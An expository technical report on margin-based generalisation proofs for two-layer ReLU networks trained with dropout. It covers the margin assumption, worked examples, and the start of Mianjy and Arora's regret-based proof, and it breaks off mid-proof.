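# Generalisation guarantees for neural networks trained with dropout: margin-based proofs and what they assume

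## What is dropout, and what would a guarantee about it say?

Dropout is a way of training a neural network that switches off a random subset of its units at every training step. After training, the whole network makes the predictions. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, in which a large network can fit chance patterns in its training examples and then do badly on new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They reasoned that if any unit may be missing at any step, training cannot settle on features that are useful only in one particular combination.

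Early experiments tested dropout on MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units at each training step and capping the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) write that dropout is widely used but that theoretical explanations of its success are still sparse.

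Unlike an error count on MNIST, which is a measurement on one data set, a generalisation guarantee is a theorem that the error on new data is at most some stated amount if the data and the training procedure satisfy certain conditions.

### The algorithm on a two-layer network

The theory mostly concerns a very small kind of network. An input x is a list of d numbers and its label y is +1 or −1. The network has m hidden units (m is its width), and unit r computes σ(w_r·x), where w_r is the unit's weight vector and σ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear function, or ReLU. The output is

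f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), summed over r = 1, …, m,

and its sign is the predicted label. Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, set each a_r to +1 or −1 at random and leave it there, so that training changes only the vectors w_r, which start as standard Gaussian draws. Each training step takes one example (x, y) and goes as follows.

1. Draw a mask: independent values b_1, …, b_m, each equal to 1 with the keep probability q and 0 otherwise.
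2. Compute the output of the sub-network that the mask leaves, g(x; W, b) = (1/√m) Σ a_r b_r σ(w_r·x).
3. Take a gradient step of size η on the loss at that output. A unit with b_r = 0 has zero gradient, so its weights stay put.
4. If any w_r is now longer than a fixed cap c, shrink it back to length c.

At test time, dropout applies no mask and multiplies every w_r by q, so that the network outputs the mean of g over all masks. That mean is q·f(x; W), and the rescaled network outputs it exactly because the ReLU satisfies σ(qz) = qσ(z). With more layers, the rescaled network only approximates the mean, but Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, found on MNIST that it took about 50 sampled sub-networks per test image to do as well as the single rescaled one. For the two-layer network above, rescaling cannot change any predicted label, because multiplying the output by a positive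 number doesn't change its sign. It does change the loss, which depends on the output's size.

Current software usually does the scaling during training instead. PyTorch's *Dropout* layer divides the surviving outputs by the keep probability in training and changes nothing in evaluation. This "inverted" dropout is equivalent once the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match. PyTorch uses p for the probability of dropping a unit, while Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping it. In this report, q is always the probability of keeping a unit.

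Step 4, the max-norm constraint, has been used with dropout from the start. Hinton and colleagues chose it over the usual penalty on large weights because it let them begin with a very large learning rate without the weights blowing up. Max-norm also helps without dropout. When Srivastava and colleagues compared methods on MNIST with one architecture, test error was 1.62% with an ordinary squared-weight penalty, 1.35% with max-norm alone, 1.25% with dropout and the squared penalty, and 1.05% with dropout and max-norm. A theorem about the four steps above therefore applies to dropout combined with max-norm.

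### Loss, error and the gap between them

Write z = y·f(x; W). This number is positive when the network classifies the example correctly and large when it does so with room to spare. The logistic loss is

ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)),

which comes to about 2.13 at z = −2, 0.69 at z = 0 and 0.007 at z = 5. Training uses it because it has a slope to follow, whereas a plain count of errors is flat almost everywhere.

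The training loss is the average of ℓ over the n training examples. The population loss is the expected value of ℓ on a fresh example from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. The test error is the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh example. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the test error is at most the population loss divided by ln 2, and a small population loss guarantees a small test error.

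With dropout, each gradient step reduces the loss of a different sub-network, but the full network is the one used after training. A proof therefore has to connect the losses of the sub-networks to the performance of the full network.

### Guarantees for a class and guarantees for a procedure

One type of theorem bounds the gap for every function in some class at once. Such results are easy to reuse because they hold however the function was found. But they do not bound the training loss. For example, a network that outputs zero for every input is useless even though it has no gap.

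The usual tool here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take a sample z_1, …, z_n, flip a fair coin for each example to get signs ε_i = ±1, and look for the function in the class whose values line up best with the signs. The average of that best alignment is the complexity. In the form that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives, averaged over samples as well,

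R_n(F) = E ( max over h in F of (1/n) Σ ε_i h(z_i) ),

where h(z_i) is the loss of one candidate network on example i (strictly, the maximum is a supremum). A class with a single function scores zero. A class of ±1-valued functions rich enough to match every pattern of signs scores 1.

The link to generalisation is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every function in the class has a gap of at most

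2 R_n(F) + B √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

as stated in *Everywhere Learning* (2026), with B a ceiling on the loss. The core of this, that the expected worst gap over the class is at most 2 R_n(F), now has a computer-checked proof in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025). The inequality is not in doubt, then. The hard part is finding a class that contains the trained network and still has a small R_n.

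For linear functions, if the inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most Λ, the complexity is at most Λ/√n. Passing the outputs through the logistic loss does not increase it, because the slope of that loss is at most 1 in absolute value. With n = 10,000 examples, the complexity bound is 0.01 for Λ = 1 but 1 for Λ = 100, which is too large to be useful for a classifier. The problem is worse for deep networks if the class allows all possible weights, since they can fit random labels; *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) concludes that the bound is then trivial. A useful bound therefore requires a smaller class, which could come from, for example, a limit on the weight norms or a proof that training never moves the weights far from their starting values.

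The other kind of theorem bounds the test error of the network that a particular training procedure produces. It covers both optimisation and generalisation, but it holds only for that procedure, with its initialisation and step size. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved such results for the two-layer network above, without dropout. For gradient descent on a fixed training set, they combined an analysis of training with Rademacher complexity and needed on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach test error ε. For stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a fresh example, they bounded the test error directly and needed on the order of 1/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 1%, that means 100 examples instead of 10,000, before constants. They remark that a sharper class-wide bound also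 gives 1/ε, but with large constants. Mianjy and Arora used the direct argument and added the dropout mask.

### What a margin buys

The direct route goes back to the perceptron, a learning rule for linear classifiers from the 1950s. It keeps a weight vector w, starting at zero, and predicts the sign of w·x. It changes w only after a mistake, by adding y·x.

Take three points in the plane: A = (0.6, 0.8) with label y = +1, and B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−1, 0) with label y = −1. The vertical axis separates the two classes. With its unit normal v = (1, 0), y(v·x) equals 0.6, 0.6 and 1 at the three points, so each lies on the correct side, at least 0.6 from the axis. No other unit vector gives a larger minimum, so the data have margin γ = 0.6.

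The rule starts with w at zero, which counts as a mistake at A, so w becomes (0.6, 0.8). At B, the product w·x is 0.28, which is positive, but the label is negative, so w becomes (1.2, 0). This w classifies all three points correctly, so the rule makes two mistakes in total.

Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that this was bound to happen. If all inputs have length at most r and some unit vector v separates them with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most r²/γ² mistakes, however long the sequence. For the three points that is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8, hence at most two. The proof, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give in a few lines, compares w with the fixed vector v:

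- Each mistake adds at least γ to v·w, so after M mistakes v·w ≥ γM.
- Each mistake adds at most r² to the squared length of w, because the update happens only when y(w·x) ≤ 0. After M mistakes the length of w is at most r√M.
- Since v has length one, v·w cannot exceed the length of w. So γM ≤ r√M, which gives M ≤ r²/γ².

The bound on the number of mistakes depends only on the margin γ, not on the dimension d. It scales as 1/γ², so reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.06 raises the maximum from two mistakes to 277.

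The limit on mistakes also limits test error if the examples arrive one at a time from the data distribution. Each prediction is then a test on fresh data, because the perceptron predicts the label before it learns from that example. Averaged over a run of T examples, the expected test error of the successive classifiers is at most r²/(γ²T), provided that the margin holds for practically every example the distribution can produce. With γ = 0.6, r = 1 and T = 1,000, the perceptron makes at most two mistakes, so this average is at most 0.2%.

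A guarantee is looser when it must hold with high probability for one final classifier. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) gives such a guarantee for a perceptron-based classifier, with the same 1/n rate, and its formula comes to about 15% at n = 1,000 with 95% confidence. The constants in such a formula are easy to overlook when only the rate is quoted, but they matter a good deal in judging whether a bound is informative for a real network.

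### When a network behaves like a linear model

None of this applies to a neural network as it stands, because the output is not linear in the weights. The way round is a first-order Taylor expansion about the initial weights W₁:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₁) + ⟨∇f(x; W₁), W − W₁⟩.

The right-hand side is linear in W. Its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; W₁), which depend on the input and the random starting weights but stay fixed during training. For the two-layer ReLU network, the block for unit r is a_r x/√m if w_r·x > 0 at the start, and zero otherwise. The expansion is exact as long as no unit switches between active and inactive on the input x, so all of the error comes from units that switch.

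In a wide network, few of them need to. If each weight vector moves about 1/√m, each unit's contribution to the output changes by about 1/m, and m such changes can add up to order one. With a million units and MNIST-sized inputs, vectors with a starting length of around 28 move about 0.001. Training is in the lazy regime when the weights stay so close to their initial values that the linear model remains accurate.

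The matching similarity measure between two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, the inner product of their gradient features:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; W₁), ∇f(x′; W₁)⟩.

At finite width, the kernel depends on the random initialisation. As the width m grows, the kernel for the network here converges to (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between x and x′. This is the ordinary inner product times the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that in the infinite-width limit it is not random and stays constant during training. Their theorem about training assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although they expected the result to hold more widely. Ji and Telgarsky handle the ReLU directly, at finite width.

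The lazy regime is convenient but may be the wrong one. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that laziness comes from the scale of the model's output rather than width as such, and that the convolutional image classifiers they tested did worse when forced into this regime. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, with features that adapt to the task. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) complains that learning through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

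In the lazy regime, though, a proof can reuse the perceptron argument, with gradient features in place of raw inputs. Dropout then multiplies each unit's block of features by its b_r. Mianjy and Arora assume that the data have a positive margin in these masked features, in the limit of infinite width. They conclude that the test error falls roughly as 1/T over T steps, provided their conditions on the width, step size and weight norms also hold.

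## What does the margin assumption say, and which data satisfy it?

The margin assumption of Mianjy and Arora concerns an average over all the hidden units that random initialisation could produce. Let z be a standard Gaussian vector, like the starting weights of a hidden unit, and let b be that unit's mask value. The data satisfy the (q, γ)-margin assumption if there is a number γ > 0 and a map ψ, which sends each z to a vector ψ(z) of length at most 1, such that

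E[ y⟨ψ(z), b x 1{z·x > 0}⟩ ] ≥ γ

for almost every example (x, y), that is, for all examples outside a set of probability zero. The expectation runs over z and b, with the example fixed. The indicator 1{z·x > 0} equals 1 if a unit with weights z is active on x, and 0 otherwise.

The vector b x 1{z·x > 0} is one unit's block of masked gradient features, without the factor a_r/√m. The vector ψ(z) is a proposed direction of movement for a unit that started at z. The assumption is that there is a single map ψ for which the average push on the output is towards the correct label, by at least γ, on every example. Some units may still push the output the wrong way on a given example.

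So ψ plays the role of the fixed unit vector v in the perceptron proof. In a network of width m, unit r gets the direction a_r ψ(w_r)/√m, and together the m directions form a vector of length at most 1. The margin of that vector on an example is an average of m random terms, which approaches the expectation above as m grows. The proof's competitor is the starting weights plus a multiple of this vector. Because ψ(z) has length at most 1 for every z, not just on average, no unit of the competitor is far from its starting point.

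Mianjy and Arora call ψ a "linear transformation", but if ψ were linear, no data would satisfy the assumption. A linear map has ψ(tz) = tψ(z), so if ψ(z) is nonzero for some z, the length of ψ(tz) exceeds 1 once t is large enough. That leaves only the zero map, whose margin is zero. Their proof uses only the cap on length and the inequality above, so ψ has to be read as a general map.

### Where the assumption comes from

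The papers that Mianjy and Arora build on define it that way. Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019) introduced the assumption for smooth activation functions in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, where ψ can be any measurable function into the unit ball. (Mianjy and Arora cite an earlier version, under another title, by Nitanda and Suzuki alone.) Ji and Telgarsky adapted the assumption to the ReLU. Neither paper uses a dropout mask, and when q = 1 the dropout version reduces to Ji and Telgarsky's.

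The margin assumption replaced a stronger one. Earlier proofs, mostly for the squared loss, assumed that the n × n matrix H of kernel values K(x_i, x_j) has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ₀. This condition does not involve the labels, and it means that the features can fit any list of n target values. Nitanda and colleagues showed that a positive λ₀ implies a margin of at least λ₀/n on the training set, up to a constant that depends on the activation function. Conversely, a positive margin bounds H from below only along vectors whose signs agree with the labels.

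For classification with the logistic loss, those are the only vectors that matter. The loss on an example always falls as the output moves further towards the correct label, so the gradient with respect to the n outputs has a fixed sign pattern. With the squared loss, an output can overshoot its target, which flips the sign of the gradient for that output.

### Two facts about γ

From here on, inputs have length 1, as in Mianjy and Arora's proofs. Γ is the largest margin available without dropout, and γ is the largest available at keep probability q.

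The margin with dropout is γ = qΓ, where q is the keep probability and Γ is the margin without the mask. The mask value b is independent of z and of the example, so it comes out of the expectation as its mean, q. Every map ψ therefore has q times the margin it would have without the mask, and the best map stays the same. If data satisfy the assumption at one keep probability, they also satisfy it with the same γ at any higher one. Masking can only shrink this margin, which affects whether the theorem can show a benefit from dropout.

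The margin γ is also at most q/2. The inner product ⟨ψ(z), x⟩ is at most 1, because both vectors have length at most 1, and a random unit is active on x with probability 1/2, so Γ is at most 1/2. At q = 0.5 the largest possible γ is 0.25, so a margin of 0.1 is large on this scale.

### Linearly separable data

Suppose a unit vector u separates the raw inputs with margin γ₀. Ji and Telgarsky use the constant map ψ(z) = u. Each active unit contributes at least γ₀ and half the units are active, so the margin is γ₀/2. With γ₀ = 0.4 and q = 0.5, this map gives γ = qγ₀/2 = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

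A map that varies with z can do better. In the perceptron example, where A = (0.6, 0.8) is positive and B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−1, 0) are negative, the constant map (1, 0) gives half the linear margin of 0.6, or 0.3. But a unit that is active on A and not on B does not have to compromise between them, and it can point straight along A. The improved map is:

- (1, 0) if the unit is active on both A and B, or on neither;
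- (0.6, 0.8), which is A itself, if it is active on A only;
- (0.6, −0.8), which is −B, if it is active on B only.

A random unit is active on both A and B with probability 0.295, and on A but not B with probability 0.205. The margin at A is therefore 0.6 × 0.295 + 1 × 0.205 ≈ 0.38. The margin at B is the same by symmetry, and the margin at C is 0.42. So Γ is at least 0.38 for these points, and γ is at least 0.19 at q = 0.5.

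### An example that no linear classifier can handle

Because units can be treated differently, the assumption can hold for data that are not linearly separable. Ji and Telgarsky's example is the noisy 2-XOR distribution. Let s = 1/√(d − 1). The first two coordinates of an input are (s, 0) or (−s, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, s) or (0, −s) when it is −1. Each of the other d − 2 coordinates is s or −s at random, independently of the label. A linear classifier cannot separate the classes because, with the noise coordinates fixed, the two positive points and the two negative points have the same midpoint.

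The separator ψ looks only at the first two coordinates of z. The two diagonals cut that plane into four regions, and ψ is constant on each:

- right region: (1, 0, 0, …, 0);
- top region: (0, −1, 0, …, 0);
- left region: (−1, 0, 0, …, 0);
- bottom region: (0, 1, 0, …, 0).

An input that begins (s, 0) has label +1. Units from the top and bottom regions contribute nothing, because their directions are perpendicular to this input. Each active unit contributes s if it is from the right region and −s if it is from the left. Units from the right are active slightly more often, because z·x contains the term s·z₁, which is positive in the right region and negative in the left, so the contributions don't fully cancel. The noise coordinates mostly determine the sign of z·x, so the difference in frequency is only of order 1/√d. Multiplying it by s gives a margin of order 1/d. The same argument applies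 to the other three kinds of input.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that this margin is at least 1/(60d) for d ≥ 3, but the constant is loose. For large d, the integral in their proof is about 1/(√2·π·d), or 0.225/d, which is more than thirteen times the stated bound. At d = 100 and q = 0.5, the bound gives γ ≥ 0.00008, while the actual margin of this separator is about 0.0011. The gap matters because conditions such as the one on width contain high powers of 1/γ.

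No other map achieves a margin much larger than order 1/d. Ji and Telgarsky point out that a kernel classifier with margin Γ needs on the order of 1/Γ² examples for a fixed accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, while Wei and colleagues had proved that any classifier based on this kind of kernel needs on the order of d² examples on these data. A much larger margin would contradict that result. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the same assumption with a closely related XOR distribution.

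### Random labels and arbitrary finite samples

Both examples so far have a strong link between inputs and labels. For an arbitrary finite sample, it is easier to work with the kernel margin γ₁, which is the best margin when ψ(z) may exceed length 1 for some z as long as its mean squared length is at most 1. It has a formula in terms of the kernel,

γ₁² = min Σ α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of examples and the minimum over non-negative weights α_i that add up to 1. The relaxed constraint can only help, so Γ ≤ γ₁. In the other direction, Ji and Telgarsky proved that Γ ≥ γ₁².

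If the labels are coin flips and α_i = 1/n in the formula, the terms with i ≠ j average to zero. The n diagonal terms remain, each equal to 1/(2n²), so the mean is 1/(2n). Ji and Telgarsky conclude that γ₁ ≤ 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, but the constant is wrong. They use Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds ten times its mean with probability at most 0.1. This gives γ₁² ≤ 5/n, so γ₁ ≤ √(5/n). The smaller bound fails for n mutually perpendicular inputs, where γ₁ equals 1/√(2n) under every labelling, about three times what they claim is the maximum.

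The correction does not change the order 1/√n, and *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) quotes only the order. With n = 10,000 random labels, the margin is at most about 0.022. In an error bound of the form 1/(γ²n), like the perceptron's, a margin of √(5/n) gives 1/5 for every n. More data therefore do not improve the bound, which is correct because there is nothing to learn from random labels.

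Ji and Telgarsky also show that almost any finite sample has a positive margin. Suppose that every pair of inputs satisfies ‖x_i − x_j‖ ≥ θ and ‖x_i + x_j‖ ≥ θ for some θ > 0, so that no two inputs are parallel. Then, by a result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least θ/(100n²), which implies Γ ≥ θ/(100n³) for any labels. For 1,000 examples with θ = 0.1, this guarantees a margin of 10⁻¹². They note that n can be replaced by the number of support vectors, the examples that determine the best separator, which may be far smaller. The result shows that a positive margin exists, but the guaranteed value is too small to be of much use in a bound.

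The condition on ‖x_i + x_j‖ excludes opposite inputs, which matters because the margin can be zero when the data contain them. Write F(x) for E[⟨ψ(z), x⟩ 1{z·x > 0}]. A random unit is active on exactly one of x and −x, so F(x) − F(−x) = ⟨E ψ(z), x⟩, which is linear in x. If x and −x always have opposite labels, a positive margin therefore implies that the data are linearly separable. Three-bit parity is a noise-free example with no positive margin. Its inputs are the eight points (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3, and the label is the sign of the product of the coordinates. Opposite inputs have opposite labels, but no linear classifier separates the data, so Γ = 0.

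Data containing opposite pairs of inputs can violate the margin assumption because the network has no bias terms. Adding a constant coordinate to every input removes these pairs and restores a positive margin. Nitanda and colleagues add a coordinate of size s to argue that the assumption holds widely. The gradient features then include those of an infinitely wide two-layer network, which can approximate any continuous function. If such a network separates a distribution with moderate weights, the distribution has a positive margin. The margin obtained this way is proportional to s, which they take to be small.

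### What the assumption rules out

Mianjy and Arora's theorem needs the margin for the whole distribution. This is a much stronger condition than a margin on one sample. Let two examples with opposite labels have inputs x and x′ at an angle θ. F must be at least Γ at one of them and at most −Γ at the other, a difference of at least 2Γ. A unit active on both inputs contributes at most ‖x − x′‖ to the difference, and a unit active on only one contributes at most 1. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

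2Γ ≤ ‖x − x′‖(π − θ)/(2π) + θ/π.

For A and B above, this gives Γ ≤ 0.38, so the three-part map is the best possible. For small angles, the bound is about Γ ≤ 0.41θ. A single pair of oppositely labelled examples one degree apart therefore limits the margin to 0.007, whatever the other data are.

Label noise therefore rules out any positive margin. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, practically every input can occur with either label, so F would have to be both positive and negative at the same input. Overlapping classes rule out a positive margin for the same reason. Any theorem whose error bound tends to zero must exclude such data, because with 1% label noise no classifier can get below 1% error on the noisy labels.

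The assumption also excludes some noiseless problems. For example, if the inputs are uniform on the unit circle and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, a linear classifier with two weights is perfect and easy to learn. But inputs with opposite labels lie arbitrarily close together near the top and bottom of the circle, so Γ = 0. Any distribution with examples right up to the boundary between the classes fails for the same reason.

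Using the margin of the sample does not give a useful bound in this case either. Among 1,000 random points on the circle, the nearest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.008 radians apart. The sample margin is then at most about 0.003, so 1/(Γ²n) is at least about 100, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. With more points, the nearest pair gets closer and this value grows. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for learning but far from necessary.

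The literature states the margin assumption both for the training set and for the distribution. Ji and Telgarsky assume a margin on the training set to bound the training loss, and on almost every example from the distribution to bound the test error. Nitanda and colleagues also note that separating the training set is enough only for the training result. Several later papers state the assumption for samples. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) assumes a margin for practically every training sample, and lets its size depend on the distribution, the dimension and the initialisation. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), which calls the assumption commonly used, states it for the features of the finite network at initialisation. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for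 Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) uses it for deeper networks.

When the data are Gaussian, it is easy to confuse a margin on the training points with a margin on the whole distribution. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives a margin of order 1/d for training points from four Gaussian clusters in an XOR arrangement. The whole distribution has no positive margin, because Gaussian tails extend everywhere and the clusters therefore overlap.

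### Do real data have this margin?

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Mianjy and Arora's paper asked why the margin assumption is necessary and why it should hold on real data sets, or on some example data. The paper's experiments do not settle the question because they measure the accuracy of networks trained on MNIST, not the margin.

Some evidence suggests that real training sets are separable. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) reports that the MNIST digits 0 and 1 are linearly separable from raw pixels, while 3 and 5 are not. With the gradient features of a ReLU network of 128 hidden units, all ten classes become linearly separable. This result supports the assumption less than it seems to, because the network's first layer has 128 × 784 ≈ 100,000 weights. There are therefore more features than the 60,000 training images, and almost any labelling would be expected to be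 separable. The size of the margin would be more informative.

The closest thing to a measurement of its size comes from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. For two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, they computed

C = √( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n ),

where y is the list of labels and H is the kernel matrix of exactly the network studied here. C was clearly smaller for the true labels than for random ones, and it rose steadily as they replaced more of the true labels by random ones.

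C gives a lower bound on the kernel margin. The shortest separator whose output equals the label exactly on every training example has length √(yᵀH⁻¹y). Rescaled to length 1, it has margin 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y), so γ₁ ≥ √(2/n)/C. If C were 0.5 on 10,000 examples, γ₁ would be at least 0.028. Under the assumption's cap on every ψ(z), the margin would be at least 0.028² ≈ 0.0008, or half that at q = 0.5. The true value could be much larger, because a separator need not match the labels exactly. The experiment therefore supports the idea that real labels have a better margin than random ones, but it does not measure the margin, and it concerns only the training sample.

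*Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) computes the margin directly for three artificial data sets that are not linearly separable, by solving the maximum-margin problem in the gradient features of randomly initialised networks. For Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions, the margin was positive on all three and grew with width. One of the three is an XOR problem designed to have the gap that the assumption needs, with points near the boundary removed. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for photographs or handwriting. A positive margin over the whole distribution would also be hard to establish from any sample, because it is ruled out if digits that two people would label differently have positive probability, however rare they are.

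## How does the margin proof bound the test error?

If the data satisfy the margin assumption, Theorem 4.1 of Mianjy and Arora bounds the test error of the two-layer ReLU network trained with dropout and a max-norm cap c. Training makes a single pass over T independent examples, so no earlier step has used the example (x_t, y_t) at step t. W_t denotes the weights just before step t, so W_1 is the random initialisation.

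### The theorem

The cap and a second quantity, λ, depend on the margin γ, the input dimension d, the width m, the step size η and the number of steps T:

c = √d + max{ 1/(14γ²), 2√(ln m) } + 1,

λ = (5/γ) ln(2ηT) + (1/γ) √( 44 ln(24ηc√m T²) ).

Suppose that η is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and that m ≥ 2401λ²/γ⁶. Then

(1/T) Σ E[R(qW_t)] ≤ 4λ²/(ηT),

where the sum runs over t = 1, …, T and R(qW_t) is the test error of the full network with its weights rescaled by the keep probability q. The expectation runs over the initialisation and the training examples.

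For a fixed margin, λ grows only logarithmically with T, so the bound falls roughly as 1/T. The condition on the width m has m on both sides, because λ depends on m. This dependence is only logarithmic, so every sufficiently large m satisfies the condition.

The theorem bounds the average error of the T networks that training passes through, not the error of the last one. At least one of them has an error no higher than the average, but finding it would take extra data. A simple alternative is to pick the stopping step uniformly at random before training, because the expected test error then equals the average.

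The constants depend on the base of the logarithm in the logistic loss. Mianjy and Arora write "log" without a base, but most of their proof works only with base 2, so that ℓ(z) = log₂(1 + e^(−z)). This loss is 1.44 times the natural-log version and equals 1 at z = 0. A misclassified example therefore has a loss of at least 1, so the expected loss is an upper bound on the test error. With the natural log, the condition η ≤ ln 2 becomes η ≤ 1, the condition Ji and Telgarsky require without dropout.

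The proof adds a dropout mask to an earlier margin proof. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) traces this kind of margin argument back to Novikoff's perceptron proof. The two arguments are closely similar, with a fixed set of weights U, called the competitor, replacing Novikoff's separator v.

### The regret inequality

Let g_t(W) be the output on x_t of the sub-network that the mask at step t leaves, and let L_t(W) = ℓ(y_t g_t(W)) be its loss. Take any competitor U whose rows are no longer than c. The proof follows the squared distance ‖W_t − U‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. One training step gives

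‖W_{t+1} − U‖² ≤ ‖W_t − U‖² − 2η⟨∇L_t(W_t), W_t − U⟩ + η²‖∇L_t(W_t)‖².

Without the max-norm constraint, expanding the square would give this as an equality. Shortening a row of W to length c never moves it farther from the corresponding row of U, because that row already has length at most c.

The middle term contains the inner product ⟨∇L_t(W_t), W_t − U⟩, which can be bounded from below. Write z = y_t g_t(W_t). By the chain rule, ∇L_t(W_t) = ℓ′(z) y_t ∇g_t(W_t). Doubling the weights of the sub-network doubles its output, and for such a function ⟨∇g_t(W_t), W_t⟩ = g_t(W_t). The inner product therefore equals ℓ′(z)(z − u), with u = y_t⟨∇g_t(W_t), U⟩. Because ℓ is convex, its tangent at z lies below the curve, so ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(z) + ℓ′(z)(u − z). Rearranging this inequality shows that the inner product is at least ℓ(z) − ℓ(u).

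Here ℓ(z) is L_t(W_t), and ℓ(u) is the loss U would have if the model were linear in the gradient features at step t. We call ℓ(u) the linearised loss of U and write it as L̄_t(U).

The last term is small enough to absorb. The gradient of g_t has length at most 1, because each of the m units contributes a block of length at most 1/√m. The slope of the loss is at most 1/ln 2 in size, and it is also at most the loss itself. With η ≤ ln 2, it follows that η²‖∇L_t(W_t)‖² ≤ ηL_t(W_t). Putting the pieces together,

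‖W_{t+1} − U‖² ≤ ‖W_t − U‖² − ηL_t(W_t) + 2ηL̄_t(U).

So a step brings the weights closer to U whenever the loss of the sub-network is more than twice the linearised loss of U. When the inequalities for all T steps are added, the intermediate distances cancel. The final distance cannot be negative, which leaves

(1/T) Σ L_t(W_t) ≤ ‖W_1 − U‖²/(ηT) + (2/T) Σ L̄_t(U).

This is called a regret inequality because, in online learning, regret is the amount by which a learner's loss exceeds a fixed competitor's. It holds for every sequence of examples and masks, at any width, and doesn't need the margin assumption. Dropout doesn't complicate this step because each sub-network is itself a two-layer ReLU network.

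The identity ⟨∇g_t(W_t), W_t⟩ = g_t(W_t) fails when training changes the weights of several layers, because doubling all of those weights more than doubles the output. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, which studies deep networks without dropout, replaces the identity with an approximation whose error shrinks as m^(−1/6), so halving the error requires 64 times the width. The resulting inequality has the same form, but with 3 in place of 2 and the competitor's actual loss in place of its linearised loss.

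### The choice of competitor

The regret inequality is useful only if some U lies close to W_1 and also has a small linearised loss at every step. Mianjy and Arora take

U = W_1 + λV,

where V is the finite-width separator with rows a_r ψ(w_{r,1})/√m. Because V has length at most 1, the squared distance from W_1 to U is at most λ², and the first term of the regret inequality is at most λ²/(ηT). Training never computes U, and nobody has to know ψ in order to run the algorithm.

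The number λ sets how far U lies from the start. If V had a margin of exactly γ at every step and W_1 contributed nothing, u would equal λγ and the linearised loss would be about e^(−λγ). Taking λ = (ln T)/γ would then make that loss about 1/T and the distance term (ln T)²/(γ²ηT). A much smaller λ would leave the competitor with too much loss, and a much larger one would only add distance.

The factor 1/γ² also appears in the perceptron's mistake bound. The extra factor (ln T)², about 85 for 10,000 examples, arises because the logistic loss is never zero. The competitor therefore has to be far enough from the initial weights to bring its loss down to about 1/T.

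In a real network, W_1 does contribute to u, and the gradient features change as the weights move. Most of the proof shows that neither effect ruins the margin.

### The competitor's margin during training

Let Δ_t = ∇g_t(W_t) − ∇g_t(W_1) be the change in the gradient features since initialisation, for the example and mask of step t. Then u splits into four terms:

y_t⟨∇g_t(W_t), U⟩ = y_t g_t(W_1) + y_t⟨Δ_t, W_1⟩ + λy_t⟨∇g_t(W_1), V⟩ + λy_t⟨Δ_t, V⟩.

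Suppose for now that no row of W_t is further than D = 7λ/(2γ√m) from its starting value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds below hold at all T steps simultaneously.

**Output at initialisation.** The first term is the output of an untrained sub-network. Dividing its hidden activations by √m gives a vector with mean squared length q/2 and, with high probability, length at most 1. The output is the sum of this vector's entries, each multiplied by its random sign a_r, so it behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation at most 1. It is therefore unlikely to fall below −√(2 ln(6T/δ)) at any of the T steps.

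This is the only term that doesn't improve with width. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* removes it in networks without dropout by initialising the hidden units in pairs with identical weights and opposite signs a_r, so that the initial output is exactly zero. Independent dropout masks would break this cancellation, because a mask often keeps one unit of a pair and drops the other.

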